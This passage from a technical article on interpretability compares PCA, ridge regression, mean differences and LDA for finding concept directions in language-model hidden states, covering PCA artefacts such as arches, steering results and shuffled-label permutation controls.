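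These experiments used only two-valued concepts and measured shifts in the probabilities of answers and words, which may not change what the model writes. The closest numeric evidence is the birth-year experiment with ridge regression, where interventions also worked best at an intermediate penalty, probably larger than accurate prediction would require. The same sweep is easy to run on a grouped quantity by computing directions for a range of λ/τ and including the plain mean difference among the candidates. One direction can then be chosen for reading by held-out R², and another for intervening by tests on separate prompts.

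## Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the only one of the four methods that does not use the target values. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) defines the first component as the unit-length direction with the largest variance. Each later component has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

The computation takes three steps:

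1. Subtract the average hidden state from every row to get the centred matrix H.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ = HᵀH/n.
3. Find the unit vectors v_i for which Σv_i = s_i²v_i, and sort them by s_i².

Here s_i² is the variance along v_i, and dividing it by the sum of all the variances gives the component's share of the total variance. With n examples, at most n − 1 components have nonzero variance, so 26 averaged hidden states have at most 25 such components.

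The principal components depend only on the covariance matrix Σ, so data with very different shapes can have the same components. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a normally distributed cloud, a set of separate clusters and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

### Three procedures with one name

Papers apply PCA to all hidden states, to value means or to differences between pairs of examples. Under the working model h = μ + a·y + ε, these choices lead to different matrices:

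| Vectors | Matrix that determines the components | Use of the target |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden states | σ_y²·aaᵀ + Σ_ε | None |
| Value means, m examples each | σ_y²·aaᵀ + Σ_ε/m | Groups the examples |
| Differences between pairs | δ²·aaᵀ + Σ_pair | Usually determines the pairs |

In the table, σ_y² is the variance of y, δ² is the average squared difference in y within a pair, and Σ_pair is the covariance of the difference in nuisance variation.

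*A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* credits the use of PCA as a probe without labelled examples to Zou and colleagues (2023). Its own version takes the first principal component of the differences between random pairs of hidden states. For random pairs, δ² is 2σ_y² and Σ_pair is 2Σ_ε, so the covariance matrix of the differences is twice that of all hidden states, and the components are the same apart from sampling error. The subtraction helps only if the two members of a pair share most of their nuisance variation, as two copies of a prompt with different years do, but building such pairs already uses the target.

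Centring can also remove the quantity from matched-pair differences. If every difference is the hidden state with the larger y minus the one with the smaller y, the average difference points along a, and standard PCA software subtracts that average. When all pairs have the same gap in y, this removes the quantity completely. Skipping the centring or reversing a random half of the pairs avoids the problem.

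The PCA probes in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* had low accuracy, which fell further when the researchers included more tokens from each answer. They suspect that PCA works only if the direction of greatest variance corresponds to the concept, which becomes less likely as the tokens become more varied. They left out the careful prompting that the method usually relies on, so their results provide little evidence about how PCA performs on matched pairs.

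### Why the first component is usually something else

The variance of all hidden states along a unit vector u is σ_y²(uᵀa)² + uᵀΣ_εu. The first component points roughly along a only if the quantity contributes more variance than any source of nuisance variation. A birth year is unlikely to do so, because the hidden state for a name contains so much other information. In the birth-year data from Llama-2-7B, the variance along the first component was several thousand times the variance along the ridge direction.

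A few very large coordinates can have the same effect. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 200 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, that coordinate holds 91% of the total variance, and the first component points almost entirely along it. A squared entry of v₁ close to 1 is a sign of this problem. Standardising the coordinates fixes it, but does not remove strong nuisance variation spread over many coordinates.

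The information of interest may therefore lie in later components. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) applied PCA to the output of one attention head in Llama 3.2 for 5,742 words and found the clearest information about consonants in components 2 and 3. Choosing such components requires labels, so it is a form of fitting. With 26 points and 25 components, even a random target typically has a correlation above 0.4 with at least one component, so the chosen component needs testing on new data.

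### What value means add and hide

Averaging the m hidden states for each value divides the covariance of the nuisance variation by m. Suppose the quantity contributes a variance of 4 along one direction and nuisance variation contributes 100 along a perpendicular one. In single hidden states, the first component is the nuisance direction, and the quantity accounts for 4% of the variance. Averaging 400 examples per value reduces the nuisance variance to 0.25, so the first component of the means is the encoding direction, with 94% of the variance.

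A component that explains 90% of the variance among value means may explain much less of the variance among single hidden states. With enough examples per value, averaging reduces unrelated variation so much that even a very weak effect can reach 90%. To find the component's share of the variance in single hidden states, one can project them onto it and divide the variance of the projections by the total variance. Averaging also doesn't remove nuisance variation that changes with the value, such as digit count.

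Value means also hide how the examples for one value are distributed. If people born in the 1920s form one cluster of politicians and another of athletes, their mean may lie in an empty region between the two. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) caution that in their analysis of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, the first component could have a high share of the variance even if the examples for one value formed several clusters.

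The first component can also hold most of the variance among the means without ordering the values. In Bassi and Tomar's results for bracket depth, it held more than 90% of the variance among the means for depths 0 to 10 in the middle and late layers, which they describe as a one-dimensional curve. But in Gemma-2-2B, the mean for depth 0 pointed in a direction of its own, while those for depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical directions. One outlier is enough to produce such a high share. If ten means coincide and the eleventh lies elsewhere, the first component holds 100% of the variance but only separates "no brackets" from "some brackets". Plotting each mean's position along the component would show whether it orders the depths.

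A quantity can be readable even if it does not dominate the differences between value means. For the order of magnitude of numbers in web text, the first component held only 40 to 62% of the variance among the means, and Bassi and Tomar saw no clear order in the PCA plot. Ridge probes still reached a held-out R² of 0.54 to 0.69 at the best layer.

### Arches and waves without a periodic code

Principal component plots of the mean hidden state for each value often show an arch, and later components often rise and fall like waves as the value increases. Any smoothly ordered set of points can produce these patterns, so they do not establish that the network represents the quantity with periodic functions.

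Suppose that a network represents the numbers 1 to 5 with four coordinates. One coordinate is 1 for numbers above 1 and 0 otherwise, another does the same for numbers above 2, and so on up to 4. The number 1 is then (0, 0, 0, 0), 3 is (1, 1, 0, 0) and 5 is (1, 1, 1, 1). No coordinate ever goes back down, and adding up the four and then adding 1 gives the number exactly. PCA on these five points gives the following positions:

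| Number | Component 1 (65% of variance) | Component 2 (18%) | Component 3 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.97 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 2 | −0.60 | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.17 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.44 | −0.23 |

Plotting component 2 against component 1 gives an arch, and component 3 looks like a higher-frequency wave. With K numbers instead of five, the position of number j along component k is proportional to cos(πk(j − ½)/K), a wave with k half-cycles over the range.

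The arch reflects a real bend. The points for 1 and 5 are a distance of 2 apart, but the four steps between them have a total length of 4, so the points can't lie on a straight line. The waves do not imply that the network has a periodic code.

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved that a random walk has the same components. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another, like the four coordinates in the example. For long walks, component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

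The first component of such a walk is half a cosine wave, which is so nearly straight that a line fitted to it predicts the step number with an R² of about 0.99, even though each step went in a new random direction. Cacioli requires the first component of the 26 averaged hidden states to correlate with log magnitude at above 0.80. Meeting this requirement is therefore evidence that the hidden states change gradually with magnitude, but weaker evidence that magnitude has a single direction.

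The waves can appear even when there is a true encoding direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out that if a long random walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the remaining components still behave like those of a random walk. The same pattern can appear in a plot of one token's hidden state across layers, because the residual stream is a running sum. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* warns that random-walk behaviour in such a plot means one has found no pattern in how the layers process the data.

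Statisticians knew the arch as the "horseshoe" long before language models. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found it in 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They used multidimensional scaling, which reconstructs the positions of points from the distances between them and gives the same result as PCA when those distances are Euclidean. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar plot.

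To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues placed the members of one party at equal intervals on a line from 0 to 1 and let each bill divide the line at a random point. A bill then acts like one of the four coordinates in the example. The distance d between two members is the share of bills on which they disagree. Because large distances are less reliable, they replaced d with 1 − e^(−d), which levels off as d grows. For a member at position x, the first two components are approximately

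sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)),

with eigenvalues of about 0.07 and 0.02. The model contains nothing periodic.

Neuroscientists have met the same artefact in recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording's article is a commentary on Shinn's "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis" (2023), which shows that oscillating components arise from signals that are merely smooth or shifted in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of shifts with a simple case. All neurons follow the same bell-shaped curve z(t), but neuron i has strength a_i and a small time shift τ_i. Its activity is then

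a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t).

When each neuron's activity follows a bell curve and the peaks are slightly offset, one principal component resembles the bell curve and the next resembles its slope, which is positive before the peak and negative after it. Together the two components look like two phases of an oscillation, although each neuron rises and falls only once. Coordinates of a hidden state that peak at slightly different numbers would produce the same pattern.

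In language models, such waves may come from the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assume that how often two years appear together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the time between them. If this association falls off exponentially as the gap grows, the principal components of the years' word vectors are sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency. The same reasoning gives a circle for the months of the year, because January follows December. The predictions closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model. Linear probes could still decode the year from the waves, so an arch in the principal components doesn't mean that a linear probe will fail.

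Several checks help to tell a periodic code from smooth ordering:

- Plot the distance between value means against the gap between the values. With smooth ordering alone, the distance keeps growing or levels off. With a code that repeats every ten numbers, it dips at gaps of 10, 20 and so on.
- Repeat the PCA on half the range. Waves due to smoothness shrink to fit the new range, so an arch that turned at 50 for the numbers 1 to 100 turns at about 25 for 1 to 50. A true period of ten remains ten.
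- Look at the order of the frequencies. Smoothness gives the slowest wave the most variance and usually adds about half a cycle with each component. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), where the task itself is periodic, the leading components have frequencies such as 35, 8 and 25, and two components with the same frequency form a circle.
- Run the same PCA on a simulated random walk with as many steps as there are values. Shuffled labels are no substitute here, because the means of shuffled groups no longer change smoothly and so do not form an arch.

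### Sign and rotation

If v is a principal component, so is −v, and the software's choice between them is arbitrary. Diaconis and colleagues could recover the order of the legislators from the horseshoe, but could not tell which end was which. A component that follows birth year may increase with the year at one layer and decrease at the next, and averaging the two vectors would cancel them. To handle this, one can compare components by the absolute value of their cosine, or choose the sign that gives a positive correlation with y on the training data.

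Components are also ambiguous when their variances are similar. If two components have equal variance, any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span are equally valid, and if the variances are merely close, sampling noise determines the pair. With 400 normally distributed examples and true variances of 2 and 1, the estimated components are typically about 4° from the true ones. With variances of 1.1 and 1, the error is often more than 20°, and the two components may swap places. In the voting data, the second and third eigenvalues were 0.00764 and 0.00634, and the model of Diaconis and colleagues predicted equal values. The components that form Karkada and colleagues' circle of months also have equal variance, so the angle at which January appears is meaningless. In such cases, comparing the planes makes more sense than comparing individual components.

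### Components as preprocessing

PCA is also useful as a step before fitting a probe. Keeping only the first k components reduces the number of weights from d to k. A least-squares probe on these components gives all the others a weight of zero, whereas ridge regression reduces the weights gradually. If V_k is the matrix with the k components as columns and u is the probe's weight vector, the direction in the original space is

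w = V_k u.

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, used 64 components for probes that distinguish rhetorical questions from real ones. One of their data sets had only 384 training examples, or six per component. They computed components separately for each data set, so the third component of one has no particular relation to the third component of another. They therefore mapped the probe directions back to the original space before comparing them.

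A probe's R² tends to grow with the number of inputs, and hidden states have many more entries than static word vectors. Barenholtz therefore also compared the two after reducing the hidden states to 300 principal components, to match the 300 entries in the word vectors.

The main risk is that the discarded components contain the quantity or help the probe cancel noise. A common rule keeps enough components to explain 90% of the variance, but in the example with one very large coordinate, it would keep only that coordinate. Choosing k by held-out R² is safer. Karkada and colleagues found that each additional wave improved the resolution of the decoded year, but the error on new data peaked when the number of components reached the number of training examples, where least squares fits the training data exactly.

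PCA can also remove unwanted variation from a direction. In experiments on pain and emotion, Barenholtz followed two earlier studies of language models and computed the principal components of control sentences or neutral dialogues, keeping enough of them to explain half of the variance. With these components as the columns of a matrix N, the cleaned version of a mean difference v is

v′ = v − NNᵀv.

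For the emotion stories, this method removed 8 to 12 components from the static vectors. It serves a similar purpose to LDA, but deletes noisy directions instead of reducing their weight. It doesn't remove all effects of word choice, since static word vectors still separated pain from control sentences with a score of 0.85 to 0.88, where chance is 0.5.

The method is riskier for a number or date, because ordinary text is rarely neutral with respect to either. If the neutral passages mention different years, their main components may include part of the direction that encodes the year, and the projection will delete it. Comparing the squared lengths of v′ and v shows how much of the mean difference was deleted, and comparing held-out R² before and after the projection shows whether the deleted part helped to predict the quantity.

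## The four methods compared on the same data

An example with only two coordinates can be worked by hand and still gives a different answer for almost every method. Suppose that the hidden state is

h₁ = y + q + e₁
h₂ = q + e₂,

where the target y has variance 1, a nuisance property q has variance 4, and the noise terms e₁ and e₂ each have variance 0.25. These variables are uncorrelated with one another. Raising y by one moves the hidden state by (1, 0), which is therefore the encoding direction, while q moves it along (1, 1). The variances are 1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.25 for h₁ and 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 for h₂, and their covariance is 4, so

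Σ = [[5.25, 4], [4, 4.25]].

With unlimited data, each method's result can be calculated exactly. Least squares multiplies the inverse of Σ by the covariance of the hidden state with y, which is (1, 0). The determinant of Σ is 5.25 × 4.25 − 16 = 6.3125, so the weights are (4.25, −4)/6.3125, or about (0.67, −0.63). These weights roughly subtract the second coordinate from the first, which cancels nearly all of q. The probe has an R² of 0.67, but its direction is 43° from the encoding direction. LDA gives the same direction.

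The mean difference is (1, 0), because q and the noise have the same average in the high and low groups. This is exactly the encoding direction, but it is poor for readout, with an R² of only 1/5.25 = 0.19, because the first coordinate contains all of q.

The principal components have variances of 8.78 and 0.72. The first, (0.75, 0.66), mostly follows the nuisance variation. It accounts for 92% of the variance but predicts y with an R² of 0.06. The second, (0.66, −0.75), has an R² of 0.61. Keeping only enough components to explain 90% of the variance would therefore drop the second component and most of the information about y.

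Ridge regression adds λ/n to both diagonal entries of Σ, which changes the direction to (4.25 + λ/n, −4). The table gives the results for three penalties.

It also shows what happens if the nuisance variation changes after fitting, either disappearing or moving the hidden state along (1, −1) instead of (1, 1). The scores are squared correlations with y, which equal R² after refitting the slope and constant.

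| Method | Direction | Angle to encoding direction | Same nuisance | No nuisance | Flipped nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, LDA | (4.25, −4) | 43° | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Ridge, λ/n = 1 | (5.25, −4) | 37° | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Ridge, λ/n = 10 | (14.25, −4) | 16° | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Ridge, λ/n = 100 | (104.25, −4) | 2° | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
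| First component | (0.75, 0.66) | 41° | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Second component | (0.66, −0.75) | 49° | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

When the nuisance flips, subtracting h₂ adds to the nuisance instead of cancelling it, and the least-squares score falls from 0.67 to 0.06. That score allows a new slope; with the original weights, R² is −6.2. The mean difference ignores h₂, so its score stays at 0.19 with either slope. The first component's score rises to 0.67 because adding the two coordinates now cancels the nuisance, but no one could have predicted this from the training data. With the original slope, its R² is only 0.12.

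Least squares is therefore the best choice for predicting y on data like the training data. The mean difference is less accurate on such data, but its score is steadier if the nuisance variation may change in unknown ways. More nuisance in h₁ would still lower that score. If q rose by 0.5 for each unit of y in the training data, the mean difference would also be 18° away from the encoding direction.

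### Accuracy in published comparisons

Most published comparisons use two-valued targets, and many use logistic regression instead of ridge. Logistic regression and ridge are both readout methods so, going by the example, they should do better than the mean difference on familiar data but may lose that advantage on unfamiliar data.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory developer and user instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain prose. They used the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict which instruction the model would follow. Yao and colleagues compared probes for detecting rhetorical questions in Twitter and Reddit posts, using Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

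In an older test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions in prompts that the models answered truthfully, then tested the probes on hard questions in the "Bob" prompts, which the models answered wrongly. A score of 0 means a probe did no better than one trained to predict the wrong answers, and 1 means it matched a probe trained on correct answers in truthful prompts. In one version of the test, the probes used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the given answer was "true" or "false".

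For comparison, the table includes Sadeghi and Becker's AUROC scores. AUROC is the chance that an example with the property scores higher than one without it.

| Comparison | Measure | Mean difference | LDA | Logistic regression | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker, truth and sentiment | AUROC | 0.60–0.89 | 0.96–0.98, with shrinkage | – | – |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 | – |
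| Yao and colleagues, Twitter | AUROC | About 0.8 | – | 0.85–0.9 | – |
| Yao and colleagues, Reddit | AUROC | About 0.8 | – | 0.8–0.85 | – |
| Mallen and colleagues, single prompts | Gap recovered | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68 | – |
| Mallen and colleagues, paired prompts | Gap recovered | 0.72 | – | 0.75 | 0.54 |

In the first four rows, where the test data resemble the training data, the readout methods do better, sometimes by a large margin. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained a classifier that saw only the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions and which side gave each one. Its accuracy was 0.80. The mean difference was barely more accurate, at 0.81, while LDA beat the classifier by 17 points. Each method was scored at its own best layer (14 for the mean difference, 26 for LDA and 20 for logistic regression), so part of the gap may come from the difference in layers.

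Converting the AUROC figures to R² makes them easier to compare with the worked example. If the two groups are the same size and their projections are normally distributed with equal variance, the R² for predicting the label is d²/(d² + 4), where d is the distance between the group averages in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 then corresponds to an R² of 0.61 to 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 to an R² of 0.03 to 0.43. The example's R² values of 0.67 and 0.19 fall within the first and second ranges, respectively.

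The readout methods lost their advantage when Mallen and colleagues tested them with single prompts, and LDA did worst. A changed covariance could explain this, as in the flipped example. But a poor estimate of the covariance could also explain it, because they had at most 4,000 training examples per data set and some of their models' hidden states have more than 4,000 dimensions. Results also differed by subject, which the averages don't show. The mean difference beat logistic regression on all five arithmetic data sets, including addition (0.87 against 0.74) and subtraction (0.68 against 0.51), but did worse on four others, including sentiment and general science. The probes were still predicting whether an answer was correct, not the size of a number.

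In the study by Yao and colleagues, the mean difference did not transfer clearly better than the other methods. When they trained on Twitter and tested on Reddit, or the reverse, all the probes had an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8. For every method, the cosine between the Twitter and Reddit directions was only about 0.2 to 0.4. The mean difference from Reddit gave high scores to long arguments built around rhetorical questions, while the one from Twitter gave high scores to short, question-like phrases. The top 1% of Reddit posts averaged 189 tokens when ranked by the Reddit direction and 126 when ranked by the Twitter direction. The label seems to have covered different kinds of text in the two sources, which changing the fitting method cannot correct.

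### Agreement and reproducibility

Probes that separate the same groups well can still point in very different directions. In the instruction conflicts, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found mean absolute cosines of 0.02 (an angle of about 89°) between the mean difference and LDA, 0.07 (about 86°) between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 (about 73°) between LDA and logistic regression.

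The cosine between the mean difference and LDA can be this low when within-group variance differs greatly between directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* proves that the two directions coincide only if the mean difference is an eigenvector of the within-group covariance matrix, and that their cosine is at least 1/r, where r is the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-group variance along any direction. Kantorovich's inequality gives the exact minimum, 2√r/(r + 1), which is 0.02 when r is 10,000.

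Yao and colleagues found more agreement. The cosine between the mean difference and logistic regression directions was mostly below 0.7 on Twitter and around 0.5 on Reddit. Fitting the probes to only 64 principal components probably brought the directions closer together. Still, the fifths of questions that the two probes ranked as most rhetorical overlapped by only about 40%. By contrast, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the groups, gave almost identical directions. Changing the loss function mattered much less than correcting for covariance.

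A direction can also change when the same method is fitted to a new sample. Gao and colleagues list stability alongside accuracy as a requirement for directions reused for steering. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured stability in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They used four models and 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages per language, on 25 topics, in English, Hausa and Yoruba. After choosing a layer on ten topics, they repeatedly split the other 15 into two groups, computed a direction from each group and took the cosine between the two directions.

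For mean differences at the last token, the average cosine was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. In the Yoruba case with a cosine of 0.10, a logistic-regression probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of messages correctly. Logistic-regression weights were less reproducible than the mean difference in all 23 usable combinations of model, language and way of combining tokens, and the 95% interval for the gap in reproducibility excluded zero in 17 of them. Said and colleagues used the same penalty throughout, so tuning it might have narrowed the gap.

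This order reverses in the worked example. With 200 normally distributed examples split at the median, sampling error typically turns the mean-difference direction by about 10°, but the least-squares direction by only about 1°. Least squares cancels the nuisance variation, which is the main source of error in the mean difference. This requires an accurate estimate of the covariance, which is easy to get in two dimensions, but Said and colleagues had about 30 pairs in each half and far more dimensions than pairs.

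A direction that is reproducible across samples may not represent the intended property. At one layer, the sentiment directions from two samples had a cosine of 0.94, but the sentiment direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long sentences from short ones.

### Steering and removal

Comparisons of steering generally favour the mean difference, with exceptions. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* fitted three kinds of probe to 384 conversations for each of several concepts, including humour, creativity and truthfulness. Its steering score divides the change in the model's behaviour by the loss of fluency. The average scores over four models and six measures were 0.29 for the mean difference, 0.21 for logistic regression and 0.20 for principal components. The mean difference had the highest average in three of the models, and logistic regression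 did in the fourth.

Much of the score for principal components came from one measure, compliance, meaning whether the model does what the user asks. They averaged 0.54 for compliance and 0.13 for the other five measures. The researchers had set out to steer appropriateness, but the direction turned out to control compliance. Their data contained both a compliant reply and a refusal for every prompt, so compliance was probably a major source of variance.

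A 2023 blog post, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, tested Llama-2-7B-chat on pairs of situations in which one is more pleasant than the other. Logistic regression was the most accurate method, at about 83%, but in later layers its direction steered the sentiment of generated text much less well than those of other methods. The post also tested whether deleting each direction from the hidden states removed the concept, by training a new classifier on separate data after the deletion. Deleting the logistic-regression direction had no visible effect on the new classifier, while deleting the mean difference or the first principal component of the pair differences removed the concept much more effectively.

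The mean difference has a mathematical advantage as a direction to delete, because removing it makes the two group averages equal, and then no linear classifier can beat a constant on the same data. For a numeric quantity y, the equivalent direction is the covariance of the hidden states with y. In the worked example this is (1, 0), and deleting it leaves only h₂, which is uncorrelated with y. Deleting the least-squares direction instead leaves a coordinate that still predicts y with an R² of 0.05. With thousands of dimensions, far more can remain, because other directions may carry the same information.

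Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its direction steered the model. They selected four kinds of conflict and measured how often Llama-3.1-8B's coherent replies followed the developer. The share was 13% without steering, 16% with the LDA direction, and 53% with the average of four logistic-regression directions, each fitted to one kind of conflict. At a lower steering strength, it was 40% with the average and 11 to 26% with the four separate directions. Averaging may cancel what is specific to each kind of conflict. They did not steer with the plain mean difference, so this experiment does not show whether it would have done better.

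In their trivia experiment, Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards "I don't know" and measured the models' written answers. The table gives the percentage-point increase in "I don't know" replies to questions that the model had previously answered wrongly and inconsistently.

| Direction | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Best direction for reading | 32 | 28 | 18 |

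The gap is clear only in LLaMA, so a direction that works well for readout does not always work badly for steering. A small test can show whether a particular direction does.

### What carries over to numbers

The trade-off between accuracy on familiar data and stability when the nuisance variation changes should also appear for numeric quantities, because least squares corrects for covariance just as LDA does. In the birth-year experiment by Emneby and colleagues, the most accurate fit had no effect when used for steering, which agrees with most of the results for two-valued quantities.

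Classification scores do not measure how closely a probe's predictions match a numeric target. If y is uniformly distributed, a probe that perfectly detects whether y is above the median, but nothing else, has a perfect classification score and an R² of 0.75, yet it cannot order two values in the same half. Steering tests are also easier to pass when the target has only two values. A shift towards positive words counts as success for sentiment, whereas an edit to a birth year should produce a particular year or decade.

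Direct comparisons on numeric targets are fewer and narrower. Emneby and colleagues compared least squares with ridge, as did Elabid and colleagues, but neither group included mean differences or LDA in the comparison. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (Rahman, Barrett and Last, 2026) compared ridge with principal components, using vectors of 64 numbers that summarise satellite data for places in the United States. The targets, such as rainfall, temperature and elevation, are continuous, but the vectors do not come from a language model.

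Ridge probes fitted to the whole country had an R² of 0.84 for rainfall and 0.98 for elevation. Rahman and colleagues then fitted directions to the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 500 places. They moved each place's vector by one standard deviation along a direction, looked up the nearest real vector and recorded the change in the target. The average change was 0.007 standard deviations along the ridge direction and 0.073 along the principal component that correlated best with the target.

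Both effects are tiny, and the comparison favours principal components. As in the birth-year swaps, the length of each push depended on the spread of the data along the direction, and leading components are chosen to have a large spread.

None of these studies ran all four methods on the same numeric quantity in a language model. Comparing them on a new quantity takes little extra compute, because all four use the same stored hidden states. The choice then depends on the purpose of the probe, the amount of data and which failures would do the most harm.

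| Method | What it optimises | Data needed | Tuning | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights | A value for every example, and many distinct values; can have fewer examples than dimensions | λ, chosen by held-out error for prediction or by interventions for steering | A small λ puts weight on quiet directions that the network does not use; predictions fail when nuisance variation changes |
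| Mean difference | The distance between two group averages | Two groups that match on other properties; copes best with few examples | Where to divide the range | Weak predictions; includes any other property that differs between the groups |
| LDA | The distance between group averages relative to the variation within groups | Many more examples than dimensions, or shrinkage | The amount of shrinkage and the number of groups | Perfect separation of the training data by chance; often steers weakly |
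| Principal components | Variance, without using the target | No target values, unless applied to value means, which need many examples per value | Which vectors to analyse and how many components to keep | Follows the strongest nuisance variation or one very large coordinate |

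## Shuffled-label controls

A probe with thousands of weights can fit targets unrelated to the hidden states. A shuffled-label control measures how high the probe scores on such targets. It randomly reassigns the target values among the examples, repeats the fit and compares the new score with the original. Only the pairing of hidden states and target values changes, so a consistent gap between the scores means that the hidden states and the targets are related.

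### The procedure

1. Fit the probe as usual, including the choice of layer and penalty, and record its score on held-out examples.
2. Permute the target values among the training examples, including any used for validation. Leave the hidden states and the split unchanged.
3. Repeat every step that uses the targets, again including the choice of layer and penalty.
4. Score the result on the held-out examples with their true targets.
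5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 m times and count b, the number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real fit.
6. Report p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shuffles only the training targets in this way. Cross-validation holds out every example at some point, so one has to shuffle all the targets. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) does this and reruns the tuning for each of its 200 shuffles. Both versions are valid because, if the targets are unrelated to the inputs, every ordering of the targets is equally likely.

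The same reasoning explains the formula for p. Without a relationship, the real score is one more draw from the distribution of shuffled scores, so it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. The chance that it comes first is 1/(m + 1). With 20 shuffles, the lowest possible p is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, however good the probe. Many researchers use b/m instead, which can give an impossible p of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, derive the resulting error rate. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, b/m produces a false positive in 2/21 of cases, or 9.5%.

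Choosing the layer again for each shuffle matters because the best of many chance scores is higher than their average. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for whether a medical answer is correct had a mean AUROC of 0.488 over all layers when the labels were shuffled. At the best layer, the mean was 0.557 and the highest value 0.622. The real probes scored 0.71 to 0.77, so the conclusion still holds, but a real score of 0.60 at the best layer would have been within the range produced by shuffled labels. Using the best layer of each shuffle also avoids testing every layer separately. For 32 separate tests, a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0016, and so at least 639 shuffles.

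The penalty λ should also be tuned again for each shuffle. Tuning on shuffled targets would usually select a large λ, which keeps held-out R² near zero. Reusing the λ tuned to the real targets may let the shuffled probes fit a lot of noise, which can lower their held-out R² and exaggerate the real probe's advantage.

Refitting a ridge probe for each shuffle takes little compute. Ridge predictions are linear in the targets, so ŷ = Πy, where the matrix Π depends only on the hidden states, the split and λ. Once Π has been computed for a given layer and λ, each shuffle requires only one multiplication. Braun (2026), who used ridge probes in *Excess Separability* to look for signs that a model had trained on a benchmark, estimates that 1,000 shuffles of 2,000 examples at 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

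Resampling only the test examples while keeping the fitted probe fixed cannot replace shuffling, because it ignores the variability of the fit. In Braun's simulations without a true effect, this resampling gave false positives in up to 8.7% of runs and shuffling in at most 2.5%, against a nominal rate of 5%. Subtracting any baseline from the score also adds uncertainty. One of Braun's results had a p-value of 0.0075 when the test treated an estimated baseline as exact, and 0.0745 after Braun included the baseline's variability.

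### What the null should look like

With n training examples in d dimensions, least squares explains about d/n of the variance of shuffled targets, as it does for any noise. On new examples, the fitted weights only add error. For normally distributed hidden states with variance in every direction, the added error averages d/(n − d − 1) times the variance of the target, so the expected held-out R² is approximately

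−d/(n − d − 1).

The table gives the values for d = 4,096. The last two columns show what a real probe would score if the best possible linear rule explained 50% or 90% of the variance.

| Training examples | Shuffled, training R² | Shuffled, held-out R² | Real, best rule 50% | Real, best rule 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 0.91 | −10.2 | −4.6 | −0.12 |
| 8,000 | 0.51 | −1.05 | −0.02 | 0.80 |
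| 45,000 | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

A training R² of 0.91 with 4,500 examples is therefore uninformative, since random targets reach it too. A shuffled score of −10 doesn't make the real probe more convincing either, because it follows from the ratio of examples to dimensions and would be the same for any real probe. The first row also shows that p is not enough on its own, since a probe with an R² of −4.6 would beat almost every shuffle and get the smallest possible p, yet predict worse than the mean.

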